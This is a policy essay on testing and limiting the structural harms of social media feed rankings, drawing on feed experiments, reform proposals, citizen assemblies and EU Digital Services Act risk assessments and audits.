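The ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The ranking showed users more opposing views, so a lack of them was not the cause. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a newer study with a similar result, in which X's feed tended to amplify posts at odds with users' stated values.

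Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. Anger and hostility fell, but the drop in hostility was mostly in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that ranked posts by satisfaction surveys instead of engagement might therefore please its users and still exceed a limit on political hostility.

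The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, which gave researchers control of the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

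The engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, reports a rise of 57.3 per cent in political posts after the election. People with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to political opponents, but they did not post, like or share differently.

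The feed that limited extreme users contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and people enjoyed Bluesky more with it after the election. Northwestern University says the feed was designed to make toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight says it only showed less from certain accounts and did not judge content. A feed built to hide toxic posts will contain fewer of them almost by definition. But if limiting a few loud accounts has the same effect, a company could reduce toxicity without deciding which posts are toxic.

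#### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking but moved particular kinds of posts within it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to intercept participants' X feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or disregard for democracy, and the extension moved posts that showed at least four. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

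One group saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts than its comparison group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree feeling thermometer (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1). Another group saw 23 per cent more of them and ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Anger, measured by questions placed in the feed, also changed by about 5 points out of 100, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

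Stray and colleagues tested five rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample of 9,386 adults included 2,729 who kept the platforms' own rankings. Two of the new rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic ones. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

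| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Index of polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between feelings for own party and the other | −1.5 degrees |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (worse) |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
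| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for violence | None detected |

The reduction in polarisation is small, and part of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The result for trust shows that a 100-point question can detect a change over months, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set a limit on it. The increase in time spent on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best available, even by the measure platforms care about most.

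People also reported worse experiences, mainly in feeds with added news or with posts that challenged stereotypes. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened experiences by 0.068. If a company had set limits on both, such a feed could help it meet the limit on polarisation while causing it to break the limit on bad experiences. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by a similar amount, with no significant effect on experiences.

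### Why the results differ

| Study | Change | Length | Effect on feelings about opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta experiments, 2020 | Ranking off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | Reactions to single tweets | One or more sessions | Worse with ranking |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved | Ten days | About 2 degrees either way |
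| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Six months | Slightly better |

The amount of hostile content removed explains more of the pattern than how long the change lasted. Duration doesn't explain why ten days of reranking had an effect when months of a chronological feed did not. In Milli and colleagues' data, a chronological feed reduced the share of political tweets that were hostile by only about a sixth. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the posts they targeted and measured a gain of 2.1 degrees. If the effect were proportional, removing a sixth would produce a gain of about 0.4 degrees, which most of these experiments were too small to detect.

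The effect may not be proportional to the change in the number of hostile posts, however. Adding only 23 per cent more hostile posts cooled people's feelings about as much as removing 91 per cent warmed them. The added posts agreed with the reader's politics, which may have given them a stronger effect, but the estimates have such wide ranges that the result could easily be due to chance.

Test results also depend on which outcome is measured. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt just after reading a tweet, and such reactions can fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions about current events shifted, but found no shift in hostility between parties, which may be more settled. A company that measured only the outcome slowest to change could miss changes in the others, and one that measured only momentary anger might block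 a feed that has no lasting effect.

None of these studies measured how creators respond. Milli and colleagues make this objection to the 2020 experiments. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own, and expect that a change for all users would reduce polarisation further because politicians and journalists would have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible but untested, and creators might instead learn to make hostile posts that a language model scores as constructive.

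Evidence on well-being is more limited. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues detected an effect. These results do not rule out an effect, and the participants were not young teenagers, the group for whom concern is greatest.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Companies also need to test changes meant to reduce harm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a campaign from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

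Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. The analysis treats each person's eight days of behaviour as independent observations, which overstates its precision, but the initial rise in late-night use is far too large for that to matter.

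Their explanation is that the recommender system had rarely shown celebrity content to some people who would have enjoyed it, so it had little chance to learn that they would. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more entertainment. Games' share of recommendations was almost 4 per cent larger than before during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the shares for books, cars and news fell.

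The reminders may also have advertised the celebrities. Users watched a larger share of the videos the app offered in nearly every category, possibly because the system matched videos to them better or because they wanted to watch more. Either way, the campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because a system that learns from behaviour would also offer more videos to people who want to watch more.

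A company that judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success. When the campaign ended, removing the boost did not restore the earlier recommendations. After a failed test, a company may therefore have to undo the change and also either restore an earlier version of the model or delete what the model learned during the test.

### Who can run the experiment

| Method | Access | Realism | Independence |
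|---|---|---|---|
| Test by the platform, alone or with academics | All posts, all devices, very large samples | High, unless the company changes the product midway | Low |
| Settings the platform already offers | Only the choices on offer | High | High |
| Browser extension | Posts the platform has sent, usually on computers only | Real feeds, but no phone apps | High |
| Open platform | The whole ranking | Real users, but of a smaller and less typical network | High |

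Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that partnerships with platforms are rare and at the company's discretion. Companies run experiments constantly but seldom disclose them, so outsiders have few ways to answer their many questions. The 2020 experiments show another weakness of partnerships. Facebook could change its ranking for its own reasons during the study, and critics later had to work out how this affected the results.

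Gauthier and colleagues avoided needing permission by paying people to stay on one of X's two tabs. This method tests the real algorithm on any device, but only as a whole, so it can't show which part of the ranking changed people's opinions. It also depends on participants keeping to the assigned tab, which about 85 per cent said they mostly did.

Browser extensions allow finer changes. Stray and colleagues' extension took the first 30 to 50 posts that each platform sent and could reorder them, delete some or add others. It did not work in phone apps, where most people use social media, so participants saw the altered feeds for only part of the time they spent on the platforms. Piccardi and colleagues could not access all of X's posts, so they had to use hostile ones from other participants' feeds. Their extension also delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened, though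 the delay was the same for every group.

People who install a researcher's software may be unusual, and many drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and the last survey had 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison. But 62 per cent of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the average effect might be different for the country as a whole.

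Open platforms remove most of the technical barriers. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that networks such as Bluesky let outsiders replace the ranking, the app or the moderation service without asking permission. But Bluesky's users lean left, and a feed that works for them may not work for teenagers on Instagram or TikTok.

Outside researchers cannot change what most of a creator's audience sees, so only the companies can test how creators respond to a new ranking. A 12-month holdout, which some reformers want to make compulsory, would give slow effects on users time to appear, but the people in it would still see whatever creators had learned to make for everybody else. To measure the effects of creators' responses, a company would have to launch a new ranking in some regions or language communities well before others, train separate models for the two groups, and ask people in both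 groups the same questions about harm.

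## Who sets the goals and who checks them

The companies that can run the best tests also have the most to lose from a bad result. Lubin and Gilbert divide the work of administering a limit into nine steps and propose that someone other than the company carry out some of them. The table applies the steps to an invented video app with 60 million monthly users, 9 million of them aged 13 to 17.

| Step | Decision to make | In the invented app |
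|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal setting | Which structural harms come first, by urgency or by how ready the measures are | Bad experiences among teenagers |
| 2. Metric definition | The measures, the groups to include and the effect that triggers action | Share with a bad experience in the past week; a rise of 0.5 points |
| 3. Usage rules | How large a product must be to fall under the limit | Quarterly tests |
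| 4. Measurement tools | Surveys, wearable devices or behaviour on the app | A survey sent outside the feed |
| 5. Team structure | Who evaluates, independently of the developers, and who oversees them | A university team |
| 6. Reporting rules | What the company and the evaluators disclose | A public summary every quarter |
| 7. Mitigation | How to track whether the company has repaired the harm | Return to the last version that passed, then a new survey |
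| 8. Escalation | What happens if the repair fails or never comes | Referral to a regulator |
| 9. Revision | How to change the harms, measures and triggers | A yearly review |

The duties grow with the number of monthly users. At 1 million, a company submits a plan for measuring structural harms, and at 10 million it collects the data. At 50 million it faces enforceable quarterly assessments, with separate results for key groups. At 100 million the assessments become monthly, and the company must also test particular launches in any part of the product with at least 50 million users. Lubin and Gilbert would include Netflix's recommendation algorithm and generative AI in large search engines, but they doubt that any news organisation is big enough to qualify.

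These tiers are based on total users, although the harm depends on how many vulnerable people a product reaches. An app with 49 million teenage users would only have to collect data, while one with 50 million pensioners would face quarterly tests.

Monthly tests also give a harmless feed more chances to fail. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing all four quarterly tests in a year and a 7 per cent chance of passing all 12 monthly tests. To keep the chance of passing every test in the year at 80 per cent, a company that has to rule out a half-point rise would need about 96,000 answers per arm for each quarterly test, or 126,000 for each monthly test.

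### A quarter in which the app misses its limit

On 1 April the evaluators choose 560,000 teenagers at random as a holdout group, which keeps the March version of the app while everyone else gets the quarter's changes. In late June the evaluators survey the holdout group and an equal number of other teenagers, and pay people to respond, so that 10 per cent do. In the holdout group, 13.0 per cent report a bad experience in the past week, compared with 13.9 per cent of the others. The plausible range for the rise is 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the app has very probably broken its limit. The best estimate is that the quarter's changes gave 81,000 more teenagers a bad experience every week.

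In Lubin and Gilbert's design, neither the users nor the people who handle the raw data know which question the study is meant to answer or which product it concerns. Only a small research group compares the results with the control group afterwards, and it learns the outcome before anyone else. A product team therefore has little chance to adjust the sample or argue with an early result.

Because the test covered the whole product, the company has to go back to the March version. To find the cause, it needs a record of what changed. Lubin and Gilbert recommend Reward Reports, a form of documentation that Gilbert helped develop. For each change, the company would record who is responsible, the reason for it, and what effects would lead the company to reverse it.

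In September the evaluators survey both groups again. Everyone has had the March version since July, so the difference should have disappeared. If it is still 0.6 points, going back to the March version was not enough to undo the harm from the changes, perhaps because teenagers still follow accounts they found in the spring.

Suppose instead that the company keeps the new version and promises a fix that doesn't work. Lubin and Gilbert call for an escalation procedure but don't specify a penalty or who would impose it. If the company had adopted the limit voluntarily, the evaluators could do little more than complain to its board or publish the result. If a law required the limit, an agency could order the company to act. Lubin and Gilbert mention the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, as a candidate. They take from public health the idea of an agency that sets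 targets and carries out inspections, but the nine steps don't give the evaluators anything like a health inspector's power to close a restaurant.

A less clear result, such as an observed rise of 0.3 points with a plausible range from −0.1 to 0.7, would be harder to handle. The app would fail a non-inferiority test because the data don't rule out a rise of half a point. But Lubin and Gilbert want the limit to bind only when there is demonstrable harm, partly because they expect American courts to ask whether it restricts platforms' speech more than necessary. By that standard, the company could keep the new version. One compromise would be to let the company keep it while the evaluators collect more answers, up to a fixed date.

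### Four bodies that could choose the limit

Lubin and Gilbert insist that companies should not choose the measures used to judge them. They want the criteria to come from sources that reflect the will of the people affected, but they would also have a body of experts choose the measures and evaluate the results. Limits on a system's effects need both expertise and public consent, which are different kinds of authority.

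| Body | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Speed | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Best on the product | Low | Weeks | It is the interested party |
| Expert panel | Best on measures | Moderate | Months | Grants and consulting work |
| Legislature or its agency | Depends on its staff | High | Often years | Lobbying and party pressure |
| Representative assembly | Low at first, higher after briefing | High if the selection is fair | A weekend to several months | Whoever picks the question and writes the briefing |

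A company can act quickly, as Facebook did when it set the first weights for "meaningful social interactions" in little more than a month. A company also has a strong reason to choose a measure on which it already does well.

Experts can prevent technical mistakes, such as using a clinical screen as a scale of symptoms, but few people know this field well, and many of them have ties to one side or the other. Lubin and colleagues disclose that three of the ten people who wrote the 2025 plan for court-ordered monitoring had consulted for an attorney general in social media litigation, and that one had received research funding from Google. Such ties give opponents a reason to reject a threshold that rests on a panel's judgement alone, even if the panel is right.

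Legislatures have the clearest right to decide how much harm is acceptable. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, American lawmakers have introduced nearly a hundred bills on recommender systems since 2023, and court challenges have delayed many of the state laws that passed. A legislature can set only the threshold and let specialists choose how to measure the harm, much as the European Union did for honeybees.

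#### Asking users and citizens

In December 2012, Facebook held a direct vote of its users on changes to its terms and data policy. Schrage (2012) reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 people voted and 88 per cent of them wanted to keep the existing documents. The result would have bound the company only if more than 30 per cent of users had voted. With over a billion users, that meant at least 300 million people, about 450 times the actual turnout.

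An assembly avoids the turnout problem by recruiting a small but varied group and giving it time to learn. In 2022 Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, brought together more than 250 Facebook users from five countries. They spent three days discussing climate posts that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers can refute. The most popular option was to inform users, for example with a label. BIT reported that participants generally opposed moving such posts down the feed because they thought this would reduce discussion. The organisers had not told them how well each option was likely to work, so they might have voted differently had they known. Their objection applies less to a limit on structural harm, which does not single out posts on any subject.

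That December, Meta and Stanford University ran a much larger forum on bullying in virtual reality. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries considered 56 proposals over a weekend, and a control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about 10 percentage points. Support for giving platforms access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent, but only 43 per cent wanted platforms to remove spaces with repeated bullying. People without technical training could evidently tell mild measures from severe ones.

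Afterwards, 79 per cent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta had promised a public response, but its *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) described the recommendations as non-binding. Meta says the forum contributed directly to one product change, a muting tool that uses automatic speech detection. Its later forums, on generative AI and AI agents, had between 503 and 1,545 participants. Meta chooses the topics, and it has never asked a forum what its feeds should aim for or how much harm is acceptable.

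Canada has used assemblies to advise government instead of a company. The Tyee (2026) describes one in which 42 randomly selected people spent more than 40 hours considering false information and harmful speech. They agreed on 43 recommendations, including a duty of care for platforms and a federal Digital Safety Commission. According to the Public Policy Forum, a seven-member commission working on the same subject in parallel also placed responsibility on platforms, and it rejected aggressive content removal. The agreement between the two groups is reassuring, but the assembly had learned from experts, so its view was not independent.

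An assembly of teenagers would be especially useful when the limit concerns harm to teenagers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *2023 Youth Assembly on Digital Rights and Safety* (2023) describes a Canadian assembly whose members wanted young people to have a larger role in making policy.

If a country is evenly split on a question, chance can move the vote of a 42-member assembly by about 15 points either way, so a 60–40 majority in the room might be a minority in the country. A sample of 6,300 reduces that error to about one point, but few organisers could give so many people 40 hours of discussion.

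None of these assemblies chose a numerical threshold, but one probably could if specialists explained the consequences of each option. For the invented app, a half-point margin allows up to 45,000 more teenagers to have a bad experience each week. A quarter-point margin would halve that number, but at a 10 per cent response rate the company would have to keep a quarter of its teenage users on the old version. An assembly could recommend one of these margins, a legislature could adopt it, and experts could choose the questionnaire. The company would supply data and estimate costs. This is slower than letting one body decide everything, but the threshold shouldn't need to change every three months.

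### The Better Feeds proposals

Lubin also belonged to the 16-member working group behind the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), as did Stray and Iyer. All three later worked on the plan for court-ordered monitoring, so similarities between the proposals are not independent support for them.

*Better Feeds* would require platforms to continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months and publish the combined results, which an independent auditor would check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would also have platforms give minors, by default, a feed that serves long-term user value, meaning what people want on reflection and over time. If a platform knows too little about what a minor values, it would have to show an unpersonalised feed. Additional guidance for governments worldwide extends the default to all users and adds a duty to measure and publish the total harm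 that recommender systems do to at-risk populations.

A platform would use people's settings, searches and survey answers, and predictions of these, to learn what they value. For instance, if a 15-year-old told the app that she wanted fewer diet videos and more videos about drumming, but kept watching diet videos, her default feed would have to follow what she asked for.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* turns the core proposals into text that legislators can adapt. The table compares both documents with the nine steps.

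| Step | *Better Feeds* and its legislative text |
|---|---|
| Goal setting | Long-term user value; harm to at-risk groups only in the worldwide guidance |
| Metric definition | Each platform chooses its own measures; no threshold |
| Usage rules | No minimum size |
| Measurement tools | Continuous holdouts of 12 months or longer |
| Team structure | A yearly independent audit at the platform's expense |
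| Reporting rules | Yearly public results, ranking weights in four bands, and the metrics used to judge product teams |
| Mitigation | No duty to act on a bad result |
| Escalation | Left to the law that adopts the text |
| Revision | A rule-making authority fills in the details |

The long holdout would catch much of the slow drift that Lubin and Gilbert's quarterly comparison can miss. With a half-point limit and 56,000 answers per arm, a feed that gets 0.1 points worse every quarter will usually pass the quarterly test, but it has only a 13 per cent chance of passing a comparison with a version from a year ago. But with the holdout, the public might wait more than a year to learn about a harmful change, so a platform could run both tests.

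The proposal to publish the metrics for product teams is also valuable. A platform may track thousands of numbers, and outsiders could not tell from a complete list which ones matter. The institute argues that the numbers managers use to judge their staff are more informative, and that a team with only engagement targets should cause alarm. The text would require platforms to disclose weights only in broad bands, which is less than X has already done by publishing the values themselves.

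*Better Feeds* is much weaker as a limit, because a company could publish a decline in long-term user value every year and change nothing. Lubin and Gilbert thought reporting alone might be enough in the United States, assuming that clear public evidence of harm would push platforms to act. Instagram's survey of bad experiences has been public since it became a court exhibit, and the arguments over Take a Break suggest that publicity works slowly and mostly through lawsuits.

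Long-term user value is also defined for each individual, so a feed could serve it and still harm relations between groups. Someone may want, on reflection, to read fierce attacks on the other party. In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, which could reinforce echo chambers.

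### Why a company might stop measuring

A company that measures harm creates evidence that its opponents can use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) lists concern about lawsuits and dependence on revenue from engagement among the reasons platforms limit what they test. Instagram reduced access to its research on teenagers after the 2021 leak, which fits this explanation.

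Companies can have a strong financial incentive not to test for harm. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that managers see a one-in-five chance that a test will reveal harm, and expect such a finding to add $500 million to the damages the company pays in court. The expected legal cost of testing is then $100 million, so a $50 million fine for not testing would not persuade them to test unless they valued the information for its own sake.

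Lawmakers could raise the cost of not testing by treating missing results as a failed test. They could also lower the cost of testing. Lubin and Gilbert suggest Congress could make assessments a condition of protection under Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A narrower protection might bar plaintiffs from using a test result if the company acted on it promptly. If this reduced the added damages to $50 million, the expected cost of testing would fall to $10 million and the same fine would be enough. But people the product had already hurt would lose evidence they might need in court.

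Under the Knight-Georgetown Institute's text, a platform publicly reports whatever metrics it uses for long-term user value. Because no particular metric is required, the platform could also be tempted to drop one that looked bad. Lubin and Gilbert's rule that others choose the measures would prevent this.

### Auditors who depend on the platform

The institute's text requires the platform to obtain and pay for its own audit. Unless later rules prevent this, the platform can presumably choose the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again the next year. The text also requires the platform to give auditors full access, but that doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

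Lubin and Gilbert want evaluators with no monetary incentive, probably from universities or non-profit organisations. But academics can also depend on platforms for data and grants. Lubin and colleagues propose that a court appoint the researchers and fund them for several years from a settlement or judgment. The researchers could examine the company's experiments and its teams' goals, and check data on individual users without taking it off the company's systems. Outside a lawsuit, a regulator could achieve much the same by collecting a fee from every platform and assigning the evaluators itself.

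Their plan also includes an independent check, an outside survey that would ask a separate sample of users the same questions. The two surveys may give different rates because different people answer them, but the gap should stay fairly stable. If the company reports 13 per cent in both spring and autumn while the outside survey rises from 15 to 17 per cent, one of the two samples has changed, and the researchers would know to look for the reason.

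This check detects only large discrepancies. If the outside survey had 10,000 respondents each time and the company's had 56,000, the gap could move by about one point by chance, so a company that understated a rise by 0.3 points would not be detected. The outside survey would be more powerful if some of its participants were also in the company's holdout group. Researchers could then compare people with and without the recent changes on any question they chose, including ones the company would rather not ask.

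### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Lubin and Gilbert compare their tests to drug trials, in which participants and the staff who handle the data don't know who received which treatment. But people agree to take part in a drug trial, whereas platform users would only receive a notice that they were contributing to evaluations, without learning what question was being studied. Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge the danger by citing Facebook's experiment on users' moods, which caused a scandal in 2014.

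The best reply is that platforms already change the feeds of randomly chosen people every day and measure the effect on engagement. Asking some of those people how they feel adds little risk, and they can ignore the survey. If the surveys were forbidden, the experiments would continue and nobody would know what harm the experiments do. Lubin and colleagues still concede that courts would have to accept standards quite different from those of health trials and university ethics boards.

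This reply is weaker when a law requires a holdout that the company would not otherwise have run. Some users would then spend a year on an old version solely for measurement. Lubin and colleagues would exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold, such as a defence against a new kind of blackmail. The exemption protects users, but the holdout then can't show whether that defence works.

Privacy is easier to protect than consent. Lubin and Gilbert would keep raw data on the company's systems, limit access to people working on the evaluation, and publish results only for groups. If they had to release more detail, they would use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out one person's answers. But if a 14-year-old answers that she feels hopeless nearly every day, nobody can offer her help because the survey is anonymous. It should at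 least show every respondent where to find help.

### The burden on smaller firms

A limit could entrench the largest platforms, because a small platform needs as many answers for a test as a large one. The table assumes that 15 per cent of an app's users are teenagers, that 10 per cent of those invited respond, and that the test has to rule out a half-point rise.

| Monthly users | Teenage users | Share of teenagers in the holdout |
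|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 750,000 | 75% |
| 10 million | 1.5 million | 37% |
| 60 million | 9 million | 6% |
| 300 million | 45 million | 1% |

The smallest app can't run the test, because the two arms together need 1.12 million teenagers. Money is less of an obstacle for larger companies. If the 60-million-user app paid each respondent $5, four surveys a year would cost about $2.2 million, or 4 cents per user.

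Lubin and Gilbert's tiers take most of this burden off smaller firms, which would only have to plan or collect data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's text applies to any platform with a recommender system, although the institute found that large holdouts are difficult for small platforms and slow down the testing of features they need to grow. A legislature that adopted the text could add a minimum size, or let the margin vary with platform size. With a margin of 2 points, the 5-million-user app would need about 35,000 teenagers in its holdout, less than 5 per cent of its teenage users. A 2-point rise there would affect 15,000 teenagers a week, compared with 45,000 for a half-point rise on the app with 60 million users. The total harm would be smaller, but each teenager on the small app would have less protection.

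## What EU and British law require and how it is enforced

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 already requires the largest platforms to look for structural harm, though it does not use that term. Its special duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these duties itself. It designated TikTok on 25 April 2023 (*TikTok under the DSA*, 2026). The latest additions, in August 2026, were ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

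The duties concern systemic risks, which cover illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Every year a listed company has to assess these risks, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. It also has to give researchers access to its data.

### The yearly cycle

| Article | Duty | Does it require a particular measure? | Does it set a threshold? | Who could set one |
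|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks | No, only a judgement of severity and probability | No | The platform |
| 35 | Reduce the risks | No | Only that measures be "effective" | The Commission, through guidelines or decisions |
| 37 | Pay for an audit | An opinion on each legal duty | For compliance, not for harm | The auditor, within the law |
| 40 | Give researchers data | No, researchers choose | No | Nobody |
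| 42 | Publish the reports | No | No | Nobody |

Under Article 34, a company must consider how the design of its recommender system affects each risk. It must do this once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. It may choose its own method and scale, so a "medium" risk may not mean the same thing across companies.

Article 35 suggests ways to reduce the risks, including testing and adapting the recommender system, but it doesn't specify what a measure has to improve, or by how much, to be effective. The Commission can issue guidelines to fill this gap. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly report on the most common risks and ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments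 critically and draw on outside research.

The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor cannot have sold the company other services in the past year or charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules reduce the auditor's incentive to be lenient, although the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform must also give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject a benchmark as too lenient, but the law does not specify an alternative.

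Article 40 could eventually provide better data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and the Commission's 2025 rules on access list A/B test results as an example of such data. However, companies don't have to run new experiments at a researcher's request.

Companies publish their assessments and audits within three months of receiving the audit, and may leave out confidential information. This schedule is slow for a product that changes every week. TikTok's 2026 assessment covers the year from April 2025, so the public could wait up to 20 months to learn about something that happened at the start of that period.

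### What the published assessments measure

TikTok's 2025 assessment covers the same harm that the Commission took up a year later. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the assessment in detail. TikTok acknowledges that "Concentrated Content", its term for similar videos in quick succession, can harm well-being even if every video follows the platform's rules. It considers 13- to 17-year-olds separately from adults but relies on the age users declare, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

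TikTok rates this harm as likely and its severity as medium-high. It rates the overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. But these ratings apply to a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. The category's rating could fall if new safeguards prevented many dangerous challenges but did nothing about concentrated content.

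TikTok's main safeguard is its dispersion models, software designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows, and says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The models must contain some rule about when to hold a video back, so TikTok presumably has a threshold for repetition that it can change whenever it likes.

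TikTok says the risk is only medium after safeguards, and cites as evidence its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion works on videos that do not break the rules. A company could double its removals while a girl with an eating disorder went on seeing as many permitted weight-loss videos as before. TikTok also reports how many people adopt the controls it gives users, but this doesn't show whether their feeds change.

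Meta's 2025 assessments for Facebook and Instagram have a similar weakness. According to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a comparison for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, they cover eight areas of systemic risk and 22 "problem areas", which follow the way Meta organises its teams. This arrangement does not clearly connect the product's design to the risks. According to Chapman and Steinberg, the first two years of assessments under the DSA mostly concerned content and users' behaviour, and included no metrics for whether safeguards worked.

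The companies did have such metrics. Chapman and Steinberg compared the assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits, which showed that often fewer than 2 per cent of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. The released documents are incomplete, and much of what they contain comes from the companies' opponents, but the companies could have put these figures in their European reports.

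To protect engagement, TikTok's leaders had limited how much a new screen-time tool could reduce usage. The limit was at first 5 per cent, or six minutes for someone who spends two hours a day on the app. If it applied to average use, a tool that few people adopted would easily stay within it. For example, if 2 per cent of users adopted a tool that halved their time on the app, average use would fall by only 1 per cent.

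#### The 2026 round

The latest assessments and audits began to appear in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that child safety dominated them. Most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. In its assessment of Facebook, Meta describes the guidelines as "fully integrated". Snapchat's assessment adds the risks of children under 13 gaining access and of criminals recruiting minors.

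In the new assessments, TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that TikTok doesn't make clear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without that total, the labelled videos could be nearly all of the synthetic ones or only a small fraction. Even with it, the figures would not measure how the videos affected people.

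#### What auditors can verify

Pornhub's 2026 audit shows that an auditor can reject a platform's reasoning. The company again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, still rated it non-compliant on protecting minors, for the second year in a row. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a site verifies age. The repeated verdict shows that a negative opinion doesn't by itself make a company change.

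Risk assessments are harder to audit. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations about how the company explains its recommender systems and assesses risks. The DSA calls for such recommendations only where the auditor's opinion on a duty is less than fully positive, so the auditor did not approve everything without reservation. But an auditor can criticize a company's procedures without measuring whether its feeds harm anyone.

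The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits for 2024–25 and found that negative opinions were most common for duties on content moderation, such as handling complaints. The Commission's requests for information mostly concerned risk assessment and mitigation, followed by recommender systems. One likely reason for the difference is that an auditor can sample complaints and count how many the platform handled properly, but nobody has defined an equivalent count for a risk to mental health.

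### The TikTok case

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In 2026 the Commission sent TikTok three sets of preliminary findings, each setting out a suspected breach and giving the company a chance to reply.

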